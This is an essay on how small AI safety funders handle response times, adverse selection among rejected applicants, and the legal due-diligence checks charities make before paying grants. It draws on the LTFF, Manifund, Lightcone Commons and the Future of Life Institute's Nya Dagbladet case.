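| LTFF, first round of 2025 | By 31 March, for applications submitted by 15 February | No figures available |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 speculation grants | Within two weeks of the round's deadline | No figures available |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | Autumn, for applications submitted by 22 April | No figures available |
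| Lightcone Commons | About two months after the deadline | First round settled by November 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | First reply in four weeks, decision in eight | Last decisions due by 18 December 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | No date given | No figures available |

Very few of these funders have published how long applicants actually waited, so the LTFF's figures from 2023 are the most informative. Its waits were not bad compared with those at traditional funders, which one experienced fundraiser guessed take three to six months on average. But an established charity can usually pay its staff while it waits, whereas a researcher living on savings may have to take another job.

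### Would fixed rounds help?

*Uncommon career advice* suggests running a fund in rounds, with applications and donations opening and closing on the same days. The managers would then know how much money they had before ranking applications, and would have no reason to hold a good one while they waited for donations. They would also set a decision date they could easily meet.

A grantmaker replied that some of their most valuable grants need an answer very quickly. Some applications also take much longer to judge than others. In a round, applicants with easy cases wait longer than necessary, and the fund may have to reject a promising but difficult application because time has run out.

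The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) tried grant rounds again in early 2025, hoping to give applicants predictable dates and to reset its funding bar by comparing many proposals at once. Urgent applications could use a fast track with a substantially higher bar. On the day the round closed, Parikh wrote in the discussion of *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025) that the next round would probably be in the following quarter, but was not sure. By March 2026, a guide to jobs in grantmaking listed the LTFF as evaluating applications on a rolling basis, so the rounds do not seem to have lasted.

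Lightspeed Grants combined a funding round with quick decisions by individuals. Habryka said every applicant heard within two weeks whether they would get a speculation grant, and that the main decisions came at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later. *Uncommon career advice* recalled a longer delay, but said Lightspeed communicated much better than the LTFF.

Lightspeed was expensive to run. It paid its evaluators $100,000 and took about eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's. He thought running it again would cost around $500,000 a year, or about 5% of what it had distributed, the same share as Lightcone Commons' fees.

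### Who could do the work?

Replacing part-time managers with full-time staff helped at Effective Altruism Grants. But Ross spent most of the first nine months repairing the programme's records and payments, and made only 11 grants, worth about $150,000.

Large funders with full-time staff have queues too. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, where plausible proposals regularly waited too long or failed because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants full-time, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. Split among 45 people, that is about $22 million each. At the LTFF's average grant size, each person would have to make more than 500 grants a year to spend that much, which helps explain why large funders prefer bigger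 grants.

Hazell made the estimate in twenty minutes, and was encouraging readers to become grantmakers. Still, Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, also said that a staff shortage had held the team back, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More staff might therefore answer applicants sooner without finding many more projects worth funding.

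The LTFF had particular trouble hiring experts in technical alignment, who generally wanted to do their own research. Bergal was not convinced they should take time away from it, which made her a poor recruiter. A former manager thought the fund should look beyond its usual circle and choose people with more time and less expertise.

The Center for AI Policy's director also wanted funders to learn from outsiders. After several funders rejected the group, the director looked up the careers of grantmaking staff at five of them, including the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found nobody with experience making grants at a conventional foundation. The director had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against written criteria and the organisers published the scores. Giving feedback under that system takes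 little extra work, because the judges have already recorded where an applicant lost points.

A rejected applicant has an obvious reason to criticise the method, but the complaint could be valid whether or not the group deserved the money. The larger difficulty is that safety funders seldom have results as easy to count as the number of people a homelessness programme houses. Someone from a conventional foundation would also need an expert's help to judge whether a research proposal made sense. They would probably be most useful for keeping records, answering emails and meeting deadlines, which went wrong at Effective Altruism Grants and the LTFF.

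Parikh doubts that the field's greatest need is more hours of evaluation. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) argues that the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well is noticing important ideas that others have missed and acting on them quickly. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time close to research or to running organisations to develop that judgement. The LTFF had relied on people who did such work themselves, but by 2026 they had other projects that seemed more valuable to them, and other funders were making many of the same kinds of grants. Legal complications within the Centre for Effective Altruism had also made some grants slow and difficult.

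But Parikh also says that dedicated staff are a great help with small grants, which made up most of the LTFF's grants. An applicant waiting to hear about $40,000 could therefore benefit from a full-time team even if Parikh is right about how to spend billions.

EA Funds is building such a team at the Transformative AI Fund. At its launch, the fund had a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring a second person to work mainly on grants. If each spent 1,500 hours a year on applications and the fund received as many as the LTFF did in 2022–23, they would have about 3.4 hours per application. That is no more than the LTFF had, going by the estimate of 1.5 full-time staff, so applicants would gain mainly from having someone whose job is to answer them.

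The new fund started with about $1 million, enough for about 29 grants of the LTFF's average size in 2022–23. Without more donations, a faster team would mostly just reject applicants sooner. The fund has promised to publish its response times in a quarterly report and expects to release the first by the end of 2026. As of early December, it does not seem to have done so.

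## Are projects that other funders have turned down worse bets?

Applicants rejected by one fund often try another, and the second fund has to decide how much the rejection matters. A rejection is a bad sign on average, but how bad depends on who declined, what they knew and whether they read the proposal at all. The second fund often doesn't know any of these things.

### Adverse selection and two related problems

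Adverse selection is the tendency of projects still looking for money to be worse than average because better-informed funders have already declined them. If two careful funders have already funded the best applications, a third has weaker ones to choose from, however good its own judgement is.

The winner's curse comes from auctions. If five companies bid for an oil field and their estimates are right on average, the highest bidder wins and has probably overestimated the field's value. Similarly, if five funders consider a project on the same day and only one wants to fund it, that funder has probably overrated it. The winner's curse can therefore affect a project that no funder has previously rejected.

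The unilateralist's curse concerns projects that do harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when any one of several well-meaning people can do something alone, it will happen more often than it should. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm. Similarly, if four funders decline a harmful project, a fifth can still fund it by honest mistake.

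In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value contains a random error. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a project whose true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, *p* is 16%, and the chance that at least one of four people makes the mistake is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. People who cannot consult each other can compensate by requiring a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and four people only if it is above 1.

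Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, treats adverse selection in grantmaking as mostly a winner's curse. If others could pay for a project, a funder's money makes a difference only when all of them have decided not to, perhaps because they know something bad about it. A fund that wants a large counterfactual impact could act as a funder of last resort and wait until everyone else has declined, but it would then be choosing among projects the others had rejected. Stein-Perlman also thinks that waiting like this is generally uncooperative.

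### How much should a rejection count?

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 projects, 300 are good and 700 are bad. Each funder approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The first funder to see them approves 210 good projects and 140 bad ones, so 60% of its approvals are good.

Now consider what happens if two equally skilled funders judge all the projects first, without consulting each other. They both reject the same 27 good projects (30% of 30%) and the same 448 bad ones (80% of 80%). A third funder looking at these 475 projects approves about 19 good ones and 90 bad ones. Only 17% of the projects it approves are good, although its judgement is the same as before.

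| What happened before this funder approved the project | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---:|
| No other funder looked at it | 60% |
| One funder may have declined it, with an even chance that it never looked | 52% |
| One funder declined it | 36% |
| Two funders declined it on the word of the same referee | 36% |
| Two funders declined it independently | 17% |

If two funders reject an applicant because they both relied on the same former colleague's opinion, their rejections count as one judgement. An applicant with many rejections might therefore be a better bet than they appear.

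Even a project with a 17% chance of being good can be worth funding. If bad projects only waste money, a $40,000 grant at those odds is worth making when a good project would be worth more than about $230,000.

The example also assumes that funders reject only projects they think are bad, but many run out of money before they can fund every project they think is good. ACX Grants funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, and Alexander wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that some were rejected because of a shortage of money or complicated conflicts of interest. If 30% of the applications (196) were good, and all 42 grants went to good ones, then 154 of the 612 rejected projects, or 25%, were also good. A rejection by ACX Grants would therefore lower the chance that a project is good from 30% to 25% at worst, whereas a rejection in the example above lowers it to 14%.

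### What the LTFF knew about projects it rejected

The LTFF's managers sometimes had good reasons for turning down a project that another funder would not have guessed. Linchuan Zhang described nine kinds of case in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), changing some details and merging some cases to protect the applicants. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of these projects.

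In two cases the managers did not know the applicant's field, so they asked somebody who did. An academic had proposed what looked like a new line of safety research, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective that rarely contributes to it, and an acquaintance in the same general field thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour. A third application came with endorsements and plenty of buzzwords, but after reading it closely the managers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.

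Some applicants had already received LTFF money. One had produced no results, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. Another had produced mediocre results, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason for rejection on the list. In two other cases, the concern was about a person. Another funder warned the LTFF about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field, and Zhang investigated rumours about an applicant's conduct and found enough to refuse the application.

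A second funder who read only the proposal would have missed most of this. But Zhang chose the cases partly because they involved risks or were interesting. The LTFF usually rejected a project because its managers thought the likely results did not justify the cost, and another funder can judge that for itself.

Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it, only more slowly. The manager looked into these grants and found that the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects and would probably have rejected some of the others. The donors could easily have avoided this mistake by emailing the fund first.

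Zhang also described a case where caution proved unnecessary. Zhang started investigating an applicant because of some minor worries about their history, but another funder had already made a grant, apparently without making the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If the other funder had waited for the LTFF, a sound project would have been delayed and perhaps lost its funding.

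### What can a missing funder mean?

The LTFF kept its reasons for rejection mostly private. Explaining them would take time and could discourage applicants or sway other funders. Some reasons also rested on information it could not share, and a funder who publicly criticises a less powerful applicant can look like a bully. Other funders often did not ask, because they did not think to check and applicants did not mention that the LTFF had turned them down.

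A new funder therefore finds it hard to tell whether the earlier funder never saw the project, or rejected it for a good reason, a bad reason, or a reason that does not matter to the new funder, such as a policy against funding a certain kind of work. In the discussion of Zhang's post, Niki Kotsenko pointed out that a rejection because of the applicant should worry every funder, while a weak proposal may have improved since. A rejection for lack of money is not evidence against the project.

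How a funder heard about a project helps show whether its lack of other funders is a bad sign. Zhang's warning was about fairly well-known projects in the usual circles, which have probably applied to the usual funds. A project that a funder hears about privately is less likely to have applied to them. The Manifund regrantor who wrote *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* had prompted three people to ask for funding who would not otherwise have done so, so their lack of other funders was hardly a bad sign. The regrantor also backed two projects that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on, and those called for more caution.

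The answer also depends on how much funders copy each other. Michael Dickens, another participant in the discussion, suggested that funders should defer to others more when most people in their field investigate for themselves, and investigate more when most people defer. Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of AI Safety Impact Markets, had heard funders reason that if the LTFF had not backed a project within its remit, something was probably wrong with the project. If several funders think this way, one mistake by the LTFF can lead them all to reject the same project. Mowshowitz expects large grantmaking organisations to repeat one another's mistakes, and lists worry about adverse selection among their faults in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

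### Should funders simply accept more failures?

Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, became somewhat more inclined to check with other funders after reading Zhang's examples. But Chen doubted that Manifund should spend much effort on adverse selection. A university wants to avoid admitting weak students because its reputation depends on the average student. A startup investor can still do well after 99 failures if the hundredth company is Facebook. Chen thought grants for the long-term future were more like startup investments.

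Jeff Kaufman replied that the investor can lose only the money invested. A grant could also do harm by funding someone whose combative campaigning puts people off, or someone who is careless with dangerous information.

Chen answered with two imaginary lists of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the other 95 are worth about nothing, so the total is +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each and the other 95 are worth about nothing, so the total is −1,000. Funding everything works well with the first list and badly with the second, although the second has twice as many successes.

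In the first list, a check that stops half the harmful projects would prevent 200 points of harm, so it would be worth making only if it had less than a 20% chance of also stopping the one success. In the second list, the same check would prevent 1,500 points of harm and would be worth making unless it stopped more than 75% of the successes. Funding everything on the first list would also be a net loss if each grant cost more than 6 points.

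To choose between the lists, a funder would need to know how bad the worst projects are compared with the best, how common each kind is, and how often a check stops or discourages a good project. Chen guessed that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and that the best ones often look unpromising at first. Manifold, Chen's prediction-market company, "looked pretty sketchy" when it applied to ACX Grants, which funded it. The start-up investor Y Combinator turned it down.

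Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation that received its first $143,000 from four people in August 2023. Timaeus grew and later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that a few such successes can prove the value of its programme, but that is true only if its other grants did little harm. The later grant also shows another funder's confidence, but the research still has to make AI safer.

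The same facts affect how many funders should have to agree before a project gets money. The table below compares four rules for the same 1,000 projects, assuming that the funders judge independently.

| Rule | Good projects funded, of 300 | Bad projects funded, of 700 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A single funder decides | 210 | 140 |
| Any one of three funders can pay | 292 | 342 |
| Two of three funders must agree | 235 | 73 |
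| All three funders must agree | 103 | 6 |

Letting any one funder approve a project funds 57 more good projects and 269 more bad ones than a majority vote would. This is better overall only if the loss from a bad project is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a good one. Small grants that achieve nothing could easily meet that condition, but a grant that does serious harm might not.

Bostrom and colleagues think a majority vote is a promising way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. They also describe the reverse problem, in which anyone can block a project, so one mistaken pessimist can stop a good one. In the table, requiring all three funders to agree loses about two-thirds of the good projects.

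They concede that following the majority might not have improved history, because dissidents and whistleblowers often did good by acting alone, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They suggest that people may remember the successes more easily, and that acting alone may have helped in the past because people were otherwise too obedient. If funders mostly defer to each other, the same could be true of them, and a few who act alone might improve the field's choices.

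Chen still held this position in June 2025. In the discussion of Nottingham (2025), *Announcing Manival*, Chen guessed, without much confidence, that the losses from adverse selection were "pretty negligible" compared with the possible gains from growing the field. Trevor Levin agreed that the field had larger problems but thought this one deserved some attention because funders could do something about it. Levin would worry most about large grants, risky projects, and people or organisations that had been around for a while. Big funders are more likely to have missed a small grant, and paying one person for a project is usually less risky than putting that person in charge of an organisation. By these standards, a small fund should worry less about a newcomer asking for $20,000 than about an established group asking for $300,000.

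### Asking earlier funders

Stein-Perlman recommends checking with other funders and experts who might know more. If an exchange of emails takes half an hour at $100 an hour, each check costs $50, so checking breaks even if it prevents one wasted $40,000 grant in every 800 checks, as long as it does not also stop good grants.

Delay is a bigger problem. Chen thought the check was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000. For smaller ones, the applicant waits longer for an answer, and a funder who asks several people has to wait for the slowest reply. A fund that works in rounds can send out one list of 40 names and ask for warnings, but a fund that accepts applications all year has to interrupt someone for each application. Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on 2 of its first 20 or so grants.

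Funders who skip the check whenever an applicant is in a hurry also give applicants a reason to hold back a request until it is urgent. Stein-Perlman advises funders not to create this incentive.

Scott Alexander asked why funders did not have a private channel for requesting information about applicants. Zhang said the LTFF was working on something similar. Parikh added that the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information fairly regularly for about a year, but that data protection and the sensitivity of the material made this hard for most applications.

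Some participants disliked the idea. One pointed out that the LTFF's reasons for not criticising applicants publicly also applied to private criticism, and might be stronger there because unfair criticism is harder to correct if the applicant never sees it. Another was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they would not tell the applicant. Chen suggested a channel where only funders could post but anyone could read.

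Zhang proposed sharing mainly what a second funder could not find out alone. This would include whether the applicant had received an earlier grant, how good any unpublished results were, and what a specialist had told the first funder about an unfamiliar field. Zhang would also share concerns about character, with limits on repeating what people had said. Zhang would not tell the second funder that a proposal had fallen below the first funder's bar, or pass on a low opinion of published research that the second funder could judge for itself. Zhang would also not share anything the applicant had said in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had interrupted the work.

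This rule would let the second funder form its own view of the proposal, which is what makes a second opinion useful. The two opinions still would not be fully independent. If the LTFF rejected a project on one scientist's advice and then passed that advice on, the second funder should not count the advice and the rejection as separate evidence.

Funders can also ask the applicant. Zhang liked the suggestion that forms should include a standard question about other funders, but deciding which ones to list would be difficult. A rejection by the US National Science Foundation, for example, would not matter much to the LTFF, while one by Lightspeed might. The answer would be more useful if applicants knew why they had been rejected. Drescher noted that some reasons would even help them. If a fund said it had declined a project because it could not find an expert to judge it, a funder who knew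 such an expert could have the project evaluated.

### Shared applications and public databases

A shared pool of applications makes it easier to see who has considered a project. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can see each other's rankings by default, and the platform plans to show them earlier comments on organisations that apply again. But if a project is missing from an evaluator's ranking, the evaluator may not have read the application. Evaluators can also warn a colleague who is too optimistic about a project, but they can't veto the grant.

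Grantmaking.ai makes more of this information public. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes planned profiles where applicants could record how long their money would last and the status of their applications to other funders. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced the site's first round, which offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Most of each application was public, and applicants had to update their pages if they received money elsewhere during the round.

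The three reviewers could see each other's private scores. One reader warned that reviewers might follow the first few comments or favour well-known names, and suggested collecting their first impressions separately. Brooks had considered hiding the scores and said the site might do so in future. Hiding them would take little effort and would help, because a reviewer who copies a colleague's low score adds no new evidence against the project.

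Negative comments are harder to handle. In April 2026, Brooks had not decided whether to publish them, screen them with AI or show them only to verified funders. Negative comments could harm the people they criticised. But a site that showed only praise would do little to protect funders from adverse selection, because a project with no endorsements might have been disliked by several reviewers or read by nobody.

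Public databases of grants have the same gap. Manifund's *Announcing Trace* counts more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003. Trace lists the grants funders made but not the applications they declined. An evaluator can see that a large funder supported an organisation two years ago and has not done so since, which is a good reason to ask why. The organisation may have lost the funder's confidence, or it may not have needed more money.

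The record of grants is incomplete too. As of late August 2026, Manifund had not yet added Lightcone Commons to Trace, and some of Trace's totals were estimates for funders that do not report their donations. Manifund also found that the public database of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, did not include its $160 million grant to Resolution. An applicant who appears to have no other funders may therefore have one whose grants are not listed.

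## What does a small funder check before it pays?

A charity may be barred from funding even a project that would be an excellent use of money. A high score from the evaluators does not show that the payment is lawful or that the recipient is fit to receive it.

In 2017, in the first round of Effective Altruism Grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) encouraged people to apply for money to study for master's degrees and doctorates. Its staff checked the rules only after advertising the grants, and found that CEA could not pay for education under its charitable objects, the purposes its governing document allows it to pursue. CEA later explained that Open Philanthropy had agreed to consider some of these applicants instead.

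### What the checks cover

The quickest checks concern identity. The funder confirms that the applicant exists, that the name matches the bank account, and that the person is not under sanctions. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main sanctions list, and a charity that pays someone on it breaks the law. According to the Council on Foundations' *To Check or Not to Check*, some grantmakers search the list routinely, while others object on ethical grounds and rely on what they already know about their grantees.

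The funder also needs to know the applicant's legal status. A registered charity must already spend its money on charitable purposes, but if the applicant is a company or an individual, the funder has to make sure the grant is spent that way. Six months of safety experiments would normally count as charitable research if the results were published openly. They might not if one company kept the results, because charities may benefit private interests only incidentally. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, treats a personal benefit as incidental when it is a necessary result or by-product of the charity's work. A reasonable salary for the researcher meets that test, but a grant that mainly raises the value of a founder's shares does not.

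Anyone who funds work on AI policy needs to consider political activity. Most US charities have a tax status called 501(c)(3), which bars them from taking part in election campaigns. It also bars them from engaging substantially in legislative activity, according to the *Audit Technique Guide For Public Charities* from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Such a charity could pay for a report on how other countries test AI models. It would have to be more careful if the author also planned to urge senators to pass a particular bill, and it would have to refuse if the money would help a candidate.

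Checking the budget guards against waste and also has a legal use. In a letter to a member of Congress, the IRS (2019) described a 1978 case about a charity that gave money to individuals. For each grant, the charity had recorded a name, an amount and a brief reason, such as "moving expenses". The US Tax Court concluded that nobody could tell from these records whether the grants served a charitable purpose. The charity could not explain how it had chosen the recipients or the amounts. A fund that gives a researcher $40,000 should therefore be able to show why it chose that amount.

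References are harder to check, because an applicant may not know anyone the funder trusts. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific thinking to school pupils at two international mathematics contests. Habryka, who wrote up the grant, did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, which he called the weakest part of the case. He was reassured that two experienced groups were working with Yagudin and that little could go wrong. He also considered the pupils' safety and expected the contest organisers to have rules for protecting minors.

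OFAC's *Risk Matrix for the Charitable Sector* rates a grantee as low risk if it has references from trusted sources, medium risk if the references come from strangers, and high risk if it has none. Many small AI safety grants would do badly on other parts of the matrix. For example, it rates a grantee with no history with any charity as high risk, which describes many independent researchers asking for their first grant. But the matrix is voluntary, and OFAC designed it mainly for charities that send money abroad, where terrorists might divert it, so a newcomer in Boston is a much smaller concern.

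### Paying individuals, companies and foreign groups

US charities may give money to individuals. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956) tells them to record each recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose, how they chose the person, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's officers or major donors.

A US public charity, which typically raises money from many donors, may also fund a company or a foreign group that has no US charitable status. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), the charity must limit the money to specific projects that serve its own purposes, keep control over how the recipient uses the money, and keep records of the spending. For example, it could pay a start-up to build a free test for deceptive models, but not give the company $100,000 to spend as it liked.

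Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face stricter rules. Before a foundation gives individuals money for study, travel or similar purposes, the IRS must approve its procedure for choosing recipients. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* explains that the selection must be objective, the selectors must not be in a position to benefit from their choices, and the foundation must plan to collect reports.

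To fund a company, the foundation is legally required to exercise "expenditure responsibility". It looks into the recipient's history and managers before paying. The recipient signs an agreement to return money it does not use for the grant's purpose, to keep accounts, and not to spend the grant on lobbying or elections. The recipient reports to the foundation each year, and the foundation reports to the IRS. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, failing any part of this makes the grant taxable. For a foreign charity, the foundation can instead get written advice from a lawyer, accountant or other qualified tax adviser that the group is equivalent to a US public charity.

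A foundation can avoid much of this work by giving to a public charity that independently chooses which individuals to fund. If the foundation picks the researcher and the charity only passes on the money, the IRS treats the gift as the foundation's own grant to an individual.

The rules in England and Wales are less elaborate. Under the Charity Commission's June 2026 guidance, *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, trustees may fund companies and other bodies that are not charities. They must check the recipient, agree in writing what the money is for, be able to monitor the spending, and restrict the grant to work that furthers their own charity's purposes. They may give unrestricted money only to a charity whose purposes are the same as their own charity's or narrower. Registration as a charity in another country gives some assurance but does not make a group a charity in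 England and Wales.

That guidance covers grants to organisations. For grants to individuals, the Charity Commission's *Chapter 2* (2011) tells trustees to check the people they fund, use clear criteria to choose them, and record their decisions.

### Who does the work when a sponsor holds the money?

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) could only recommend grants. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), its fiscal sponsor, which decided whether it could pay them. In April 2019 the fund published a list of 23 recommended grants, 20 of them to named individuals, and warned at the start that all of them still had to pass CEA's due diligence. CEA would check that each grant fitted its charitable objectives and that it could practically send the money.

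A sponsor needs the power to refuse because an unlawful grant would put its own tax status at risk, whoever liked the proposal.

This power can affect a fund's choices even when the sponsor never uses it. Parikh gave legal risk as one reason for closing the LTFF in 2026. Most of the fund's grants were well within what CEA could do, but many of those that most excited Parikh and the other managers also created the most legal risk for CEA, including grants to individuals and for-profit companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh gradually came to consider only what CEA could easily handle. A project dropped for this reason would not appear in any count of CEA's refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many good grants the fund missed.

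Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it. The Transformative AI Fund has the same parent charity and still accepts unusual projects, which CEA is trying to make easier to approve.

Manifund is a charity, so its staff can both approve and pay a grant that a regrantor has chosen. In internal notes on the legal rules, staff worried that they had to document whether a project was charitable, not just check. They considered commenting on each project to explain why it passed, and concluded that foreign grantees needed to track their spending. These were working notes, and Manifund may do things differently now.

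EA Funds once discussed having Manifund pay its grants. In Manifund's notes of those talks, the usual fee is 5% for public grants and the suggested fee for private ones is as much as 30%, which Parikh thought very high. EA Funds also wanted to know how Manifund checked each project and whether its own lawyers could take part, though that might have slowed the grants.

On *Lightcone Commons*, more people share the checks. An evaluator who recommends a group that has not applied must describe its legal form and do some basic fraud checks. The platform's non-profit does the final due diligence on charitable grants and pays them, while a separate company signs contracts with recipients that are not charities. Habryka can refuse to process a grant through either body, in which case the funder can still pay the recipient directly but must take on the legal checks too. If CEA refused a grant, the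 LTFF's managers could get it funded only by finding an outside donor.

Funders on the platform can also choose how closely to check their direct grantors' quick grants. They can review each one themselves, have the platform's staff go through a simple checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. The fastest option leaves most of the checking to the grantor, who already favors the project.

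The form of a payment can matter as much as its purpose. Lightcone Commons has difficulty paying applicants in India because a law tightly controls foreign donations. One Indian reader argued that the law does not cover payment for services, and asked whether the platform's company could buy research under a contract instead. Habryka agreed that this might be much easier and said he would look into it.

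### The Future of Life Institute and Nya Dagbladet

In August 2022, the Future of Life Institute promised $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of a Swedish online newspaper, Nya Dagbladet, were setting up. The newspaper had published Holocaust revisionism and supported "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organisation that investigates extremism, found the promise in public records and reported it in January 2023.

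Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, made the promise in a signed letter. According to Expo, the institute would pay as soon as the foundation could show that it was officially registered. The foundation registered on 20 October and so met the letter's condition, which concerned only its legal status and not what its editors published.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step process. The institute receives a proposal, vets it, decides that it intends to fund it, tells the applicant, investigates further, offers a contract, and pays. In this case, the institute sent the applicant a letter in August saying it intended to fund the proposal, but the proposal failed the further investigation in November. The institute concluded that "our vetting was insufficient but our due diligence process succeeded".

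That is fair about the money, since the institute neither signed a contract nor paid anything. But it had made a written promise before doing the check that ruled the foundation out, and the foundation used that promise. When a Swedish official doubted that the foundation could survive on its initial funds of about $9,500, its chairman replied in September that an American foundation had approved $100,000. The official would not count money that had not yet arrived.

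The institute initially classed the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment. Tegmark told VICE World News that the outlet played down its extremism, and that people now used such labels so loosely that many accusations were questionable. Reading the newspaper's own articles would have resolved the doubt. On Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, for example, its editor-in-chief published an editorial disputing that six million Jews were murdered, which someone who read Swedish could probably have found in an afternoon. Asking whether anyone else had funded the newspaper would have been less useful, because the Swedish authorities gave it about $30,000 in 2021, a year after turning it down.

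Tegmark's brother had also written for the newspaper. The institute said he was unpaid and would not have received any of the grant.

Only the institute and its lawyers have vouched for the date of the withdrawal. When Expo asked about the grant in mid-December, Tegmark replied that the institute had not approved any grants in Scandinavia. He stopped answering after Expo sent him the letter. The institute later explained that his mother had died on the day Expo first wrote. His denial is hard to reconcile with the letter unless a grant counts as approved only once there is a contract. Still, Expo found nothing that contradicts the institute's claim that it had rejected the proposal in November.

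Afterwards, the institute said it would ask for more information about unfamiliar organisations, their staff and their history before taking a proposal further. It would not need to do this for, say, a major university. It also promised more internal review and, in some cases, outside review. The useful check should then happen before the institute makes any promise. It would also have helped if the letter had told the foundation that the grant still depended on further checks, as the LTFF told everyone about its grants in 2019.

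### How much checking is $10,000 worth?

Suppose calling an applicant's referees takes two hours, at $100 an hour. If one grant in 100 would otherwise be wasted on an unsuitable person, and the calls catch half of these cases, they save an average of 0.5% of each grant. That is $50 on a grant of $10,000 and $2,500 on a grant of $500,000. The calls save more than their $200 cost on grants above $40,000, which is close to the LTFF's average grant.

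Some checks do not depend on this arithmetic, because paying someone on a sanctions list is illegal whatever the amount. A small grant can also do damage that far outweighs the money involved. The Future of Life Institute lost no money on Nya Dagbladet, but the affair embarrassed it, and would have done so almost as much if the institute had promised only $10,000.

Regulators expect funders to use this kind of judgement. The IRS lets a private foundation vary its inquiries according to the grant's size and purpose and the foundation's past experience with the recipient. The Charity Commission also considers the amount important, but warns trustees that it cannot be the only factor and that even small grants need proper safeguards if they are very risky.

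A small fund might divide its effort like this:

| Check | $10,000 to a researcher | $500,000 to a new organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and sanctions | Match the name to the bank account and search the lists | Do the same for the organisation, its directors and its owners |
| Legal status and purpose | Write a paragraph on why the work is charitable | Read the governing document and ask a lawyer about anything unusual |
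| Budget | Compare the request with normal living costs | Examine the accounts, salaries and other income |
| References | Call one person if nobody at the fund knows the applicant | Speak to several people, including former staff and earlier funders |
| Public record | Search for the applicant's name and read some of their work | Read what the leaders have published, in the original language |
| Payment and reports | Pay at once and ask for a short report at the end | Pay in instalments, each after a progress report |

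The checks in the first column might take two or three hours, which would cost 2% to 3% of a $10,000 grant. The same share of a $500,000 grant would pay for at least 100 hours, which is more than most of these checks need. The fund should check a $10,000 grant more like those in the second column if the work involves children, dangerous biological information or an election.

### How can a fund look into rumours fairly?

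The Future of Life Institute was right that people use the word "extremist" carelessly, but it was wrong to leave the accusation unresolved when it could have checked it by reading the newspaper. Rumours about a person's conduct are harder to settle because there is often no written evidence to check.

When someone reports a problem with an applicant, a fund can first ask whether that person saw it happen and whether there are messages or other witnesses. The fund should then tell the applicant the substance of the complaint and give them a chance to answer. This is difficult in a small field, where even a vague description can reveal who complained. If the fund has to withhold the complaint to protect that person, it should give the complaint less weight, since the applicant may have an answer the fund hasn't heard.

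How much proof the fund needs depends on what it plans to do. It can turn down a $10,000 request over a serious, unresolved doubt, since the applicant can try elsewhere. It should be much surer before warning other funders, because a false warning could lead all of them to reject the applicant. Minor worries can prove groundless, as they did for one applicant Zhang investigated.

Applicants can't easily object to these checks. In *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026), the MacArthur Foundation acknowledges the imbalance of power, explains the process to applicants and invites their questions. A small fund could do much the same with a paragraph on its application form.

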